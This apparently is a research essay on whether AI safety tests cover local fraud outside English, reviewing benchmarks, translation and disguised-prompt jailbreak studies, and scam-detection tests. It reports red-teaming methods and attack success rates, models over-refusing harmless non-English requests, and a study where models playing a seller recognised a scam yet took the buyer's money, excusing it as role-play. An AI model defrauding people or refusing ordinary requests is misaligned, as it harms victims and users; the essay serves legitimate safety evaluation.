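### A fraud test in nine languages

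The Swahili test was part of a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and elsewhere. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report testing two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents could use simulated tools such as email and payments. About half the tasks concerned fraud and the rest leaks of sensitive information. The exercise dates from July 2025 or earlier, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on it, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, that month.

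Most of the fraud tasks came from public English-language benchmarks. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks in the exercise's list of sources. The participants translated everything from English and changed names and places inconsistently. One fraud task required the agent to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number. The Telugu version also required this American document unless a translator changed it.

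The agents handled about 40 percent of the English tasks safely, slightly more than in the other languages. The advantage appeared in only one of the two models, and the ranking of languages varied with the type of task. Each language had 156 tasks, run once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Native speakers also found translation errors that made some tools fail, and some of these failures were scored as unsafe. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that models are less safe in other languages. It is better evidence that fraud material in other languages was scarce, since nine governments and public bodies with native speakers on hand still had to build most of a fraud test from English material.

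### Fraud data outside safety research

Surveys of AI safety mostly miss the datasets that researchers use to build fraud detectors. Pritom and colleagues list 15 public collections used in research on text-message fraud. Ten are in English, two in Bengali, one in Korean and one in Portuguese, and one mixes English with Hindi and Telugu. Their English-only search may have missed others.

The table shows seven of the collections. The last column includes ordinary unwanted advertising where the creators did not separate it from fraud.

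| Source | Language | Messages | Fraud or spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites that display texts sent to shared numbers, 2023 | English | 68,029 | 68,029 |
| Mostly British and Singaporean texts, 2011 | English | 5,574 | 747 |
| Twenty volunteers in Nigeria, 2015 | English | 5,240 | 2,350 |
| India, 2018 | 91% English, some Hindi and Telugu | 4,567 | 1,211 |
| South Korea, 2024 | Korean | 43,209 | 615 |
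| Bengali texts, 2025 | Bengali | 2,772 | 924 |
| Mozambique, 2025 | Portuguese | 2,561 | 552 |

Counting by language makes the collections look more Western than they are, because the English ones include messages from Nigeria and Singapore. Counting messages can make them look less Western, since the Korean collection is one of the largest but only 615 of its messages are fraudulent. Some English collections also overlap heavily. One from 2022 took 4,753 of its 5,971 messages from the 2011 collection in the table.

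Researchers use that 2011 collection most, and one detector classified 99.84 percent of its messages correctly. Its characteristic words include "prize", "tone" (as in ringtone) and "nokia", while those of an American collection from 2024 include "package", "refund" and "irs" (the American tax authority). A detector could do very well on the older collection and be of little use to an American today, so a test can miss the frauds people meet even in the language and region it was made for.

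About 86 percent of the messages in the American collection contain a web link, but none of the 552 fraudulent messages from Mozambique does. Of those 552, 324 contain a phone number. A model that had learned from American examples to look for suspicious links would not flag any of the Mozambican messages.

East Asia is well represented in data on telephone fraud. In *TeleAntiFraud-28k*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), many of whom work for the telephone company China Mobile, present a Chinese dataset of audio and text for detecting such fraud. The Korean scam corpus described earlier is larger than any of the text-message collections. Fraud against Icelandic pensioners, for example, is probably not covered by anything comparable. Coverage therefore does not divide simply between Western countries and the rest. Countries where a telephone company, police force or ministry collects fraud cases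 and works with AI researchers have good data, and several of them are in East Asia.

The existence of a fraud dataset does not mean, however, that developers use it for safety training. Building a fraud detector requires a label for each call or message. Training a chatbot also requires examples of good answers to worried customers and of requests the chatbot should refuse. There is no public information on whether any leading developer has converted the Chinese or Korean material in this way.

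### A safety test made in Taiwan

At least one safety benchmark draws on local fraud patterns. For *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half harmful and half harmless. Two of the six categories are scams and unlawful financial advice. The local patterns include fake notices from the shopping site Shopee, "investment teachers" who recruit in LINE groups, and the story that a victim must go to a cash machine to cancel an instalment plan. Many harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones, so a model cannot do well by reacting to certain words.

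Hsu and colleagues also trained a safety classifier, Breeze Guard, on human-checked synthetic examples of Taiwanese harms. They compared its F1 score with that of Granite Guardian 3.3, a general safety classifier of the same size from IBM. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Breeze Guard scored 0.17 higher overall, 0.43 higher on financial advice and 0.66 higher on scams. It did slightly worse than Granite Guardian on two English benchmarks.

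A difference of 0.66 is very large, and it fits the idea that general safety training misses local fraud. But besides its knowledge of Taiwan, Breeze Guard had the advantage of being trained on the same six categories as the test. Those categories count a close imitation of a fraudulent message as harmful in itself. A general classifier may look for harmful requests and let a fake Shopee notice pass because it contains none. If so, it might do just as badly on a fake Amazon notice in English. Testing both classifiers on American scam messages under the same definition would show how much of the difference comes from knowledge of Taiwanese fraud.

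Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs local knowledge before safety training starts, because safety training mainly adjusts where the model separates safe from harmful content. Breeze Guard was built on a model that had already learned from a large body of Taiwanese text. If the hypothesis is right, adding a few local scam examples to a model that knows little about Taiwan would help less than the F1 scores suggest. The comparison with Granite Guardian does not isolate the effect of background knowledge, because the two models also differ in safety training.

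### Gaikwad's argument

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tries to explain why the omissions these surveys describe would persist even as testing improves. It responds to studies in which automated red-teaming found more failures than human testers did, at lower cost. Gaikwad thinks people who conclude from this that human testers are becoming unnecessary confuse searching a list of harms thoroughly with having the right list.

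One of his precedents is about fraud. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Criminals exploited badly built systems and careless procedures, which the cryptographers were not examining. Another precedent is the pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people, and it missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

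The argument about AI has three claims.

**Tests reflect the people who make them.** The makers decide which harms, attacks and settings to include, and they choose those they know. Gaikwad says that today these involve the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. The general claim is very plausible, and the Taiwanese benchmark illustrates it as well as any American one does. But Gaikwad's description of today's makers is less accurate for fraud, because so much of the work comes from China, Korea and Singapore.

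**A test rarely finds harms that it leaves out.** For a fixed set of prompts, this is close to true by definition, since a test without lease fraud cannot record a failure on lease fraud. Gaikwad needs evidence on whether results for the included harms predict results for the others. He cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries from 155 African experts, which found that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in practice. He also cites an automated method that found up to 195 percent more failures in non-English conversations than in English ones. That comparison is hard to interpret because the non-English conversations had several turns and the English ones had only one.

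Automated attackers cannot add a missing category of harm, because they rewrite prompts and search only within the harms they have been given. According to Gaikwad, noticing that a category is missing usually requires familiarity with a place where that harm occurs. A program told to find more ways to elicit phishing emails will produce better phishing emails, but nothing in that instruction would lead it to rental fraud in Korea.

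Gaikwad lists three findings that would count against his argument. The first is that an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list discovers local harms as often as local people do. The second is that the harms English tests miss are scattered at random across languages and countries. The third is that reports of harm reach developers as quickly in other languages as in English.

### Zero failures in English, 35 in five other languages

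In a small test of the second of these, Gaikwad used software to translate 100 harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and used another small model to judge whether each answer was safe. The tested model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so he then dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text because they measured ability more than safety.

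On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. It gave five in Tagalog, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali, for a total of 35 out of 375, or 9.3 percent. The model gave 24 unsafe answers to the 125 requests that included a passage of background material, and 11 to the 250 plain requests.

Gaikwad's statistical test treats the 375 requests as separate, but they are 75 requests repeated five times, so a few troublesome ones could account for much of the total. The difference is still unlikely to be chance. In Swahili alone, eight requests failed that had not failed in English, and none failed in English but not in Swahili. If the two languages were equally safe, all eight would fall on the Swahili side only once in 256 tries.

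Measurement error is a bigger worry than chance. The judge may have been less accurate outside English, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind one of the highest rates. Gaikwad calls the figures a lower bound because other work found larger problems with fully localised prompts, but errors by the translator or the judge could have made the rates too high.

The more important limitation is that the experiment changes only the language of requests that all came from the English collection. In the matched comparison proposed at the start, this would mean testing the American fraud in Korean without testing a Korean fraud. The experiment shows that a model can fail on harms already on a list when someone writes the requests in Swahili. Translating the list cannot test Gaikwad's main argument, which concerns harms missing from it.

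### Search engines and lessons from misuse

Automation is no longer confined to a fixed list. Models with web search proposed country-specific harms for XL-SafetyBench, a ten-country benchmark. This doesn't meet Gaikwad's first condition, which concerns an attacker limited to an English-centred list, but it makes the condition much less important, because few developers would insist on such a limit if a few searches could remove it.

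Someone still has to tell a model with search which country to look at, and the model will mainly find frauds that people have written about. Jeonse fraud would be easy to find because Korean newspapers have covered it for years. The Kenyan fraud in which a fake customer-care agent sends someone to a mobile-money shop would be harder to find if Safaricom hadn't published a warning about it. Search therefore helps most with frauds that are well documented locally but missing from safety data, which probably include most of the costly ones.

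The other objection is that developers learn from misuse after release, so a gap in the original tests may not last. There is good evidence that this has happened for language. In 2023, researchers got GPT-4 to answer 79 percent of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that developers had largely fixed this weakness for single messages. But in conversations with several turns, models still gave harmful responses in the same kind of languages roughly 42 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model and language. Developers seem to have fixed the failure that was easiest to measure, but most frauds unfold over several turns.

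Gaikwad accepts that such fixes work but argues they depend on which incidents reach the developer. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm that only Hausa newspapers report may never enter them. Faster updates would then mainly improve protection where it is already good.

Developers' own monitoring partly addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on news reports or complaints. If a fraudster uses a model, its developer can see the fraud being prepared, in any language. In June 2025, OpenAI described a job scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. OpenAI learned of the Kinyarwanda messages sooner this way than it would have from any of the benchmarks above. That October, it described scam networks that appeared to be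 in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Anthropic reported in August 2025 on a Telegram bot for romance scammers that used Claude and had more than 10,000 monthly users.

The companies chose which cases to publish, so these cases can't show how often frauds in each region are discovered. They also over-represent organised groups that work across borders and need a lot of text in languages they don't speak. A Korean landlord who hides a mortgage doesn't need a chatbot, and the developer of an open model can't see what someone does with it on his own computer.

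Monitoring for misuse is also much better suited to detecting failures of refusal than failures of recognition. Suppose the market trader in Lagos shows a chatbot a forged notice of a bank transfer, and the chatbot tells her it looks genuine. She hands over the goods. The developer sees an ordinary conversation about a bank notice, with no offender in it and nothing that breaks the usage policy. When she discovers the loss, she will probably complain to her bank rather than to the developer.

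## Whether models refuse to help with local fraud

A model may refuse to help with a fraud that does not appear in its safety examples. The matched comparison proposed at the start can test this by presenting a Western fraud and a local one in both English and the local language. The invented figures below show how to read the results.

| Share of requests answered unsafely | Western fraud | Local fraud |
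|---|---|---|
| In English | 5% | 9% |
| In the local language | 12% | 30% |

Changing only the language raises the rate of unsafe answers by 7 percentage points, and changing only the fraud from Western to local raises it by 4. If these effects added up, the model would give unsafe answers to 16 percent of the requests about local fraud in the local language. The actual rate is 30 percent, so the other 14 points come from the combination. A tester who only translated requests about Western fraud would report a rate of 12 percent.

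The argument's third premise is that refusal does not carry over to frauds that safety training omitted. If that is true, the right-hand column should contain more unsafe answers than the left. If only the rows differed, a developer might fix the problem with more safety training in the local language, even if that training included no local frauds.

Most published studies fill only some of the cells. Gaikwad's experiment translated Western requests, so it covered only the left-hand column. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested Nigerian requests in English and Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used South Asian requests in 12 languages. Choi and colleagues compared American requests in English with, for example, Korean requests in Korean, so language and content changed together. Only *ROK-FORTRESS*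 (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) filled all four cells, with requests about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. None of these studies tested fraud alone.

| Study | Western content, English | Western content, local language | Local content, English | Local content, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Said and Sani | No | No | Yes | Yes |
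| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | No | No | For reference | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### English and Hausa

GPT-4's 79 percent failure rate on translated requests in 2023 suggested that models were less safe in languages with little training data. Said and Sani cite that result but found a more complicated pattern in three models from late 2025.

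HausaSafety is a collection of 60 harmful requests set in Nigeria, including some about Yahoo-Yahoo fraud. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. Each request has one plain form and three indirect ones in each of two languages, so the three models each answered 480 requests, for a total of 1,440 answers.

| Share of safe answers | All forms, English | All forms, Hausa | Plain form, English | Plain form, Hausa |
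|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | 61.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| Average | 36.0% | 34.4% | 42.8% | 37.2% |

On average, the models were only slightly less safe in Hausa than in English. But GPT-5.1 was much less safe in Hausa, where its safe answers to plain requests fell from 37 out of 60 to 18. Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa by 7.5 points, but this is a difference of only 18 answers out of 240, all based on the same 60 requests, so it could be chance. The form of the request mattered more than its language. The three models' combined share of safe answers ranged from 15.6 to 57.2 percent, depending on the form.

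The 79 percent figure from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to newer models. Newer models gave unsafe answers about 66 percent of the time in Hausa, which is not much lower, but they also did so about 64 percent of the time in English. The two studies also used different requests and models, so their results can't be compared directly to measure progress.

Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more in Hausa because it is less certain what the request means. If so, Claude may also refuse harmless requests in Hausa. They tested only harmful requests, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

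A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested six older models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged separately whether each model had understood the request and whether its answer was harmful. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28 percent of the Yoruba requests. Refusal rates reached 69 percent in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba, where models often gave irrelevant answers instead of refusing. This lack of understanding protects potential victims only until a later model is better at Yoruba.

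Both Nigerian studies used single-message requests. Longer conversations appear riskier in several African languages. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), human testers got harmful responses 75.82 percent of the time over several turns, compared with 59.84 percent for automatically translated prompts.

### Twelve languages, one request

Results in one local language may not apply to another, even within the same country. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 requests, some of them harmless, about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages. They used GPT-4o to label each answer from ten models as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8 percent of the requests got the same label in every language.

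This is less serious than it sounds, partly because labels can differ even when no answer helps anyone do harm. For example, a model might give a harmless explanation in Hindi and refuse in Odia. A single different label among the 12 also counts as disagreement. If a model got its usual label 85 percent of the time, independently in each language, all 12 answers would get that label only about 14 percent of the time (0.85¹² ≈ 0.14). The paper also reports consistency scores for individual models, which range from 58.0 to 84.8 percent and must use a looser measure.

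Still, the differences between languages matter for testing. Hindi and Marathi had relatively high shares of safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, refused 61.6 percent of the harmless requests in Punjabi. Hindi is the only South Asian language among the seven in Anthropic's published tests, and a good score in Hindi is weak evidence of how a model will behave in Odia. However, none of the study's nine request categories covers fraud, and most of the models are old, so the study supports general caution about languages more than any claim about local scams.

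### Nigerian fraud without a Western comparison

Said and Sani also report results by type of harm. On financial crime, the three models gave safe answers 33.3 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 39.4 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.2 percent. Said and Sani attribute these results to safety training built mainly on Western threats, which they say overlooks local schemes such as Yahoo-Yahoo.

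This may be right, but the experiment cannot show it because it did not include a matched set of Western frauds, which might have drawn just as many unsafe answers from the same models. "Financial crime" also includes money laundering and tax evasion, so the figure does not measure fraud alone.

The other categories give some reason to doubt the explanation. Across all types of harm, 35.2 percent of answers were safe, so financial crime was only slightly worse than average. The rate was also 33.3 percent for social engineering, which here includes cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters. Developers probably worry less about these than about weapons in any country, so a model might answer a request because it seems minor rather than because it is Nigerian.

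Yahoo-Yahoo is also an odd example of a blind spot because it is well documented in English. A forged bank notice aimed at a Lagos trader would better test whether models lack local knowledge.

Said and Sani found that 41.7 percent of the test prompts got unsafe answers from all three models, and they attribute this to shared cultural blind spots. If the models had failed independently, at their average rates, the figure would have been about 27 percent, so they do tend to fail on the same prompts. But this could also be because the same indirect forms get past all three models, or because all three treat the same offences as minor. Testing the models on sixty American requests of similar seriousness, in the same four forms, would help to separate these explanations.

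Errors by the judge are a smaller problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers and agreed with human experts on 234 out of 270. In 26 of the 36 disagreements, it missed harm that the experts saw, so the models were probably somewhat less safe than the figures suggest. It also seems to have scored Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same company, too leniently. On a sample of 150 answers, it rated Gemini 3 Pro as safe 26 percent of the time, while GPT-4o rated it as safe 18 percent of the time.

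### Local harms in ten countries

Choi and colleagues compared local harms with more familiar ones in XL-SafetyBench. The benchmark has five categories of harm, including criminal activity. Each category contains five types of harm that are the same for every country and five that are specific to one country. The shared crimes include voice phishing and cryptocurrency scams. To find the country-specific harms, a model searched the web for a country's laws, social problems and documented cases, then proposed candidates. A second model checked these, and two native speakers who had lived in the country for at least 15 years ranked those that remained. Jeonse fraud entered the Korean set this way.

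Models then wrote requests in the country's main language, and the native speakers chose three for each type of harm, for a total of 150 per country. An automated attacker disguised each request, retrying until the disguise worked on a practice model. It did the same with two other practice models, producing three disguised versions of each request, or 450 prompts per country.

The ten countries are the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Choi and colleagues tested 37 models. Ten were leading international models, which they tested on every country, and 27 were built for particular countries, which they tested only on the country each was built for. GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers were unsafe and agreed with human raters on 82.9 percent of a sample of 700. The table shows results for five of the international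 models in five of the countries.

| Attack success rate (%) | United States | Spain | India | South Korea | UAE | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 48.2 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 63.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
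| Average of all ten models | 34.5 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 44.8 |

The United States had the lowest average, as the gap hypothesis predicts. But France, Germany and Spain averaged 45.3 percent, higher than the 40.0 percent for India, Indonesia and Türkiye, so the other countries don't fit a pattern of better protection in the West. A division between English and other languages fits the figures somewhat better, but it doesn't explain the large differences among the other languages.

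General ability in a language doesn't seem to explain the differences in attack success rates between countries. The ten models scored almost the same in Turkish and Korean on a test of general knowledge, 84.5 and 84.4 percent, yet the attack success rate was 39.1 percent for Türkiye and 52.8 percent for South Korea. Each country was tested in only one language, so the South Korean result could be due to the language, the harms specific to South Korea, or both.

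Grok 4.20 shows the clearest gap between the United States and other countries, with unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the American prompts and at least 21 percent of the prompts for every other country. Its developer may have concentrated safety training on English, on American harms or on both, but the results don't show which. For a Korean, though, the choice of model matters much more than the difference between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.9 percent of the Korean prompts, and Mistral Large 3 to 99.1 percent.

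### A difference of 1.1 points

The comparison between shared and country-specific harms is more relevant to the third premise. Models gave unsafe answers 45.3 percent of the time for country-specific harms and 44.2 percent for shared ones. The gap should have been much larger if refusal did not carry over to unfamiliar harms.

Choi and colleagues reply that the shared requests also contained local detail. A phishing request for Korea, for example, would involve a Korean bank or messaging app. The 1.1 points therefore measure the difference between a familiar type of harm with local detail and a type that is itself local, not the effect of adapting an American fraud to Korea.

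The comparison still matters because translated tests leave out harms such as jeonse fraud. A difference of 1.1 points suggests that models refuse these harms about as often as others. The difference may be small partly because four of the ten models had little room to differ, with attack success rates below 6 percent or above 90 percent. But the average difference among the other six was only 1.6 points, with Grok's the largest at 4.3.

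The selection of prompts is a more serious problem. The attacker kept disguising each request until it worked on the practice models. A request about a familiar scam, which those models might refuse at once, could therefore end up with a stronger disguise than a request about jeonse fraud. This would make the two kinds of harm look more alike than they are. Testing the undisguised requests would avoid this problem, and they would also be closer to what an ordinary fraudster types.

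The practice models all came from OpenAI and Google, so the disguises may work better on those companies' newer models than on Claude or Grok. This makes comparisons between developers less reliable, but it should matter less for comparisons between shared and specific harms within the same model.

The 1.1-point difference also covers hate speech, self-harm, social conflict and political misinformation, as well as fraud. A model could be much worse at refusing local fraud requests and slightly better at refusing local hate speech requests, and still produce the same figure. The average attack success rate for criminal activity as a whole was 44.8 percent, the same as for all harms together.

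The models built for particular countries gave unsafe answers to about 62 percent of the prompts, while the international models averaged about 46 percent in the same nine countries (no American group was included). This is another test of whether missing local knowledge is to blame, because if it were, the local models should do well on prompts from their own countries. Many of the local models are small and have probably had less safety training, so the two groups are not evenly matched. But the result does suggest that proficiency in a country's language is not enough to make a model refuse.

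Some local models had low attack success rates because many of their answers were irrelevant or incoherent, as with the older models in Yoruba. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0 percent of the French prompts, but 62.9 percent of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. India's Sarvam-105B had a higher attack success rate, 34.7 percent, but it was better at refusing. It properly refused 63.7 percent of the prompts, and only 1.6 percent of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

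### The same request in two countries and two languages

Lee and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, separated the effect of a request's language from the effect of its content. For 670 harmful requests, Korean-speaking experts replaced American agencies, places and laws with comparable Korean ones. The team produced both the American and the Korean version of each request in English and in Korean. Another 565 requests contained no local references, so only the language changed. Of the 1,235 requests, 135 concerned fraud, such as financial crime, impersonation and counterfeiting, and another 98 concerned privacy violations and scams.

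For each request, the experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful information that a response might contain. A panel of three models answered these questions about each response from the 14 models tested. The answers determined a harm score from 0 to 100, with more serious information weighted more heavily. A refusal scored 0.

Harm scores were 4.5 points lower on average with a Korean setting than with an American one, and 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues had instead expected Korean settings to get past safeguards built around Western threats. For criminal requests, the Korean setting lowered the score by 4.1 points and the Korean language by 12.8. In English, the Korean setting lowered the scores of all 14 models.

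These results count against the third premise, at least for Korea, but they are hard to reconcile with the high Korean attack success rate in XL-SafetyBench. The way the prompts were made probably explains part of the difference. Lee and colleagues used disguises that had been refined on models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in an American setting and then translated. Wording that gets a model to comply in English may not work in Korean. Choi and colleagues had the attacker refine its prompts in each country's own language, as a determined offender in Seoul presumably would.

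Lee and colleagues checked this by removing the disguises and asking for the same harmful help in one or two plain sentences. The average difference between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points, but its direction varied by type of model. The five closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open international models, which anyone can download, complied 6.0 points more often. On average, the models complied with 9.6 percent of the plain requests, so a difference of six points is large.

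The open models are the greater concern for Korean fraud victims, because an offender can choose the model most likely to help. Better refusals in Claude or GPT don't stop someone who can download another model and ask it for help in plain Korean.

Some of the extra safety in Korean was over-refusal. Models also refused more harmless requests in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as many. But even when Lee and colleagues left out the refusals, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean.

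The main limitation for local fraud, as with CultureGuard, is that replacing American details with Korean ones cannot produce a fraud that has no American counterpart. This method can test whether unfamiliar names make a model less careful, and here they did not.

Lee and colleagues mention two other Korean benchmarks with the opposite result. In CAGE, prompts adapted to Korean culture got more unsafe answers than direct translations did. The same was true of inputs grounded in Korean culture in KSAFE-MM, which also uses images. KSAFE-MM uses new harmful requests about Korea rather than American ones with the names replaced. These results may mean that models cope well with a familiar crime in a Korean setting but badly with harms that exist only in Korea. The 1.1-point difference in XL-SafetyBench doesn't fit that explanation well, though the benchmark's selection of prompts may have hidden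 a larger gap.

A direct test would start with Korean frauds and match each to a similar American one, instead of the other way round. Jeonse fraud could be paired with an American scheme in which someone hides a debt on a property from a buyer. Neither request would be a translation of the other, so experts would have to judge whether the two were equally harmful and explicit. With 50 such pairs in both languages, a tester could check for the first time whether models are less likely to refuse to help with local fraud.

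### Recognising a scam and running it anyway

Even a perfectly matched test would be hard to interpret if models were bad at refusing Western fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), most models, including ones as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, were bad at refusing an American fraud in English, the kind of fraud that safety training should cover best.

In one scam, a seller on Facebook Marketplace offers free garden furniture, asks the buyer to pay for delivery in advance, and never sends it. Squire asked ten models to play the seller, using ordinary instructions that did not call this a scam or try to get around the model's safeguards. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities that ranged from trusting to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each kind of buyer, for a total of 1,200 across the ten models.

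The buyer paid in advance in 737 of these conversations, or 61 percent. Most of the others ended with the buyer walking away. The table shows seven of the models, with 120 conversations each.

| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 7 | 88 |
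| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 55 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 1 | 2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro both rarely refused or warned, but Opus usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which removes the fraud. Buyers paid Opus in advance 25 times and GPT 90 times. Judging the models by refusals alone would therefore be misleading, so Squire recommends also scoring what happens to the victim's money.

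The study also separates failing to recognise fraud from failing to act on it. Recognising a scam helped, but not reliably. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of them and paid in the other 133, or 28 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the scam in 105 conversations and still took the money in 65 of them. The buyer paid in all 11 conversations where Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of recognising the scam.

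The models' reasoning partly explains why. Some decided the seller was honest because it intended to deliver the furniture, although there was no furniture. Others treated the conversation as role-play and carried on. Squire concludes that the models were judging their own honesty rather than the buyer's risk. The reasoning of GPT-6.1 Sol Pro was encrypted, so nobody can tell how often it recognised the scam.

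This makes the low scores on Nigerian financial crime harder to interpret. If most models will run a familiar American scam in English, a model that helps with a Nigerian scam may be helping for the same reasons. Adding examples of local fraud to safety training would do little to stop a model that recognises the fraud and then generates a justification for continuing.

The experiment is a useful model for testing local fraud because its instructions are harmlessly worded, and many of the Kenyan and Korean frauds also consist of requests that look ordinary out of context, such as returning money sent by mistake or signing a lease. A tester could run the conversation with an American delivery fee and a Kenyan mobile-money request, each in English and Swahili, and measure how often the victim's money moved.

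Some details would have to change along with the payment system. In conversations that the seller neither refused nor ended with a warning, the guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller could be found, paid only 21 percent of the time, while the other three kinds of buyer paid 87 to 92 percent of the time. The most willing sellers satisfied the guarded buyer by inventing a name and phone number. A Kenyan buyer might instead ask a supposed acquaintance for his home name, which the model could not safely invent because the buyer would already know it.

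The payment rates are little guide to how often real people would pay, because the buyers were models that wanted the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. A more suspicious model would also have played a more suspicious buyer. This would be a serious flaw in a test across languages, because if a model understood Swahili poorly, its buyer might pay less often, and its seller would look safer. Using the same buyer model throughout would help only if it behaved equally well in both languages. Native speakers playing the buyers would be slower and more expensive, but they would be better judges of whether the seller was convincing.

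## Whether models recognise local fraud aimed at users or at themselves

The simplest test of recognition is to show a model a message and ask whether it is a scam. Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) did this in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* with 175,430 messages and conversations that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked four models one short question, as a worried user might. To measure false alarms, they asked the same question about a large set of ordinary conversations.

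Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, did best, missing 6.9 percent of the scams and raising false alarms on 0.5 percent of the ordinary conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8 percent of the scams. Mistral Fraud, a model trained on invented fraud transcripts, labelled 60.2 percent of the ordinary conversations as scams.

All four models had the most trouble with wrong-number scams, which begin with a friendly text apparently meant for someone else. They did much better on fake parcel and road-toll notices, which mostly reuse the same wording and contain a link. This suggests that an unfamiliar fraud is hardest to recognise when its wording is ordinary. The Kenyan request for 1,950 shillings for exam supplies would probably be harder for a model to recognise than a fake notice from an unfamiliar foreign courier.

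Lu and colleagues didn't test this directly. They removed messages in other languages, and about 81 percent of the phone numbers in the collection use the numbering system shared by the United States and Canada. The ordinary conversations are chats about general topics, so they are also poor substitutes for genuine messages from banks and landlords. A false alarm rate of 0.5 percent on such chats is weak evidence of how often Llama would reject a real M-PESA notice.

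Some of the apparent misses may also have been correct answers. Lu and colleagues treated the posts as scams, but people often post messages because they aren't sure whether they're scams. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,270 Reddit posts in which people asked whether something was a scam. They found 716 scams, 118 legitimate messages and 436 cases that even experts couldn't settle without more information, such as the sender's address.

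### Scam, clean or uncertain

Those posts are part of a benchmark of 2,742 English messages. Topcuoglu and colleagues tested nine older models on it, asking them to label each message as scam, clean or uncertain. The best results were 65 percent correct for Llama 3.1 70B, after it saw ten labelled examples, and 64 percent for OpenAI's o1. A model that answered "scam" every time would have scored 47 percent.

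With a simple prompt, o1 detected 92 percent of the scams but classified only 58 percent of the legitimate messages as clean. It labelled just 23 percent of the unclear messages as uncertain, which matters a good deal for local fraud. When a model lacks information about how a Kenyan landlord normally announces a new payment number, the best answer is often to say that the message could be real or fake and suggest a way to check.

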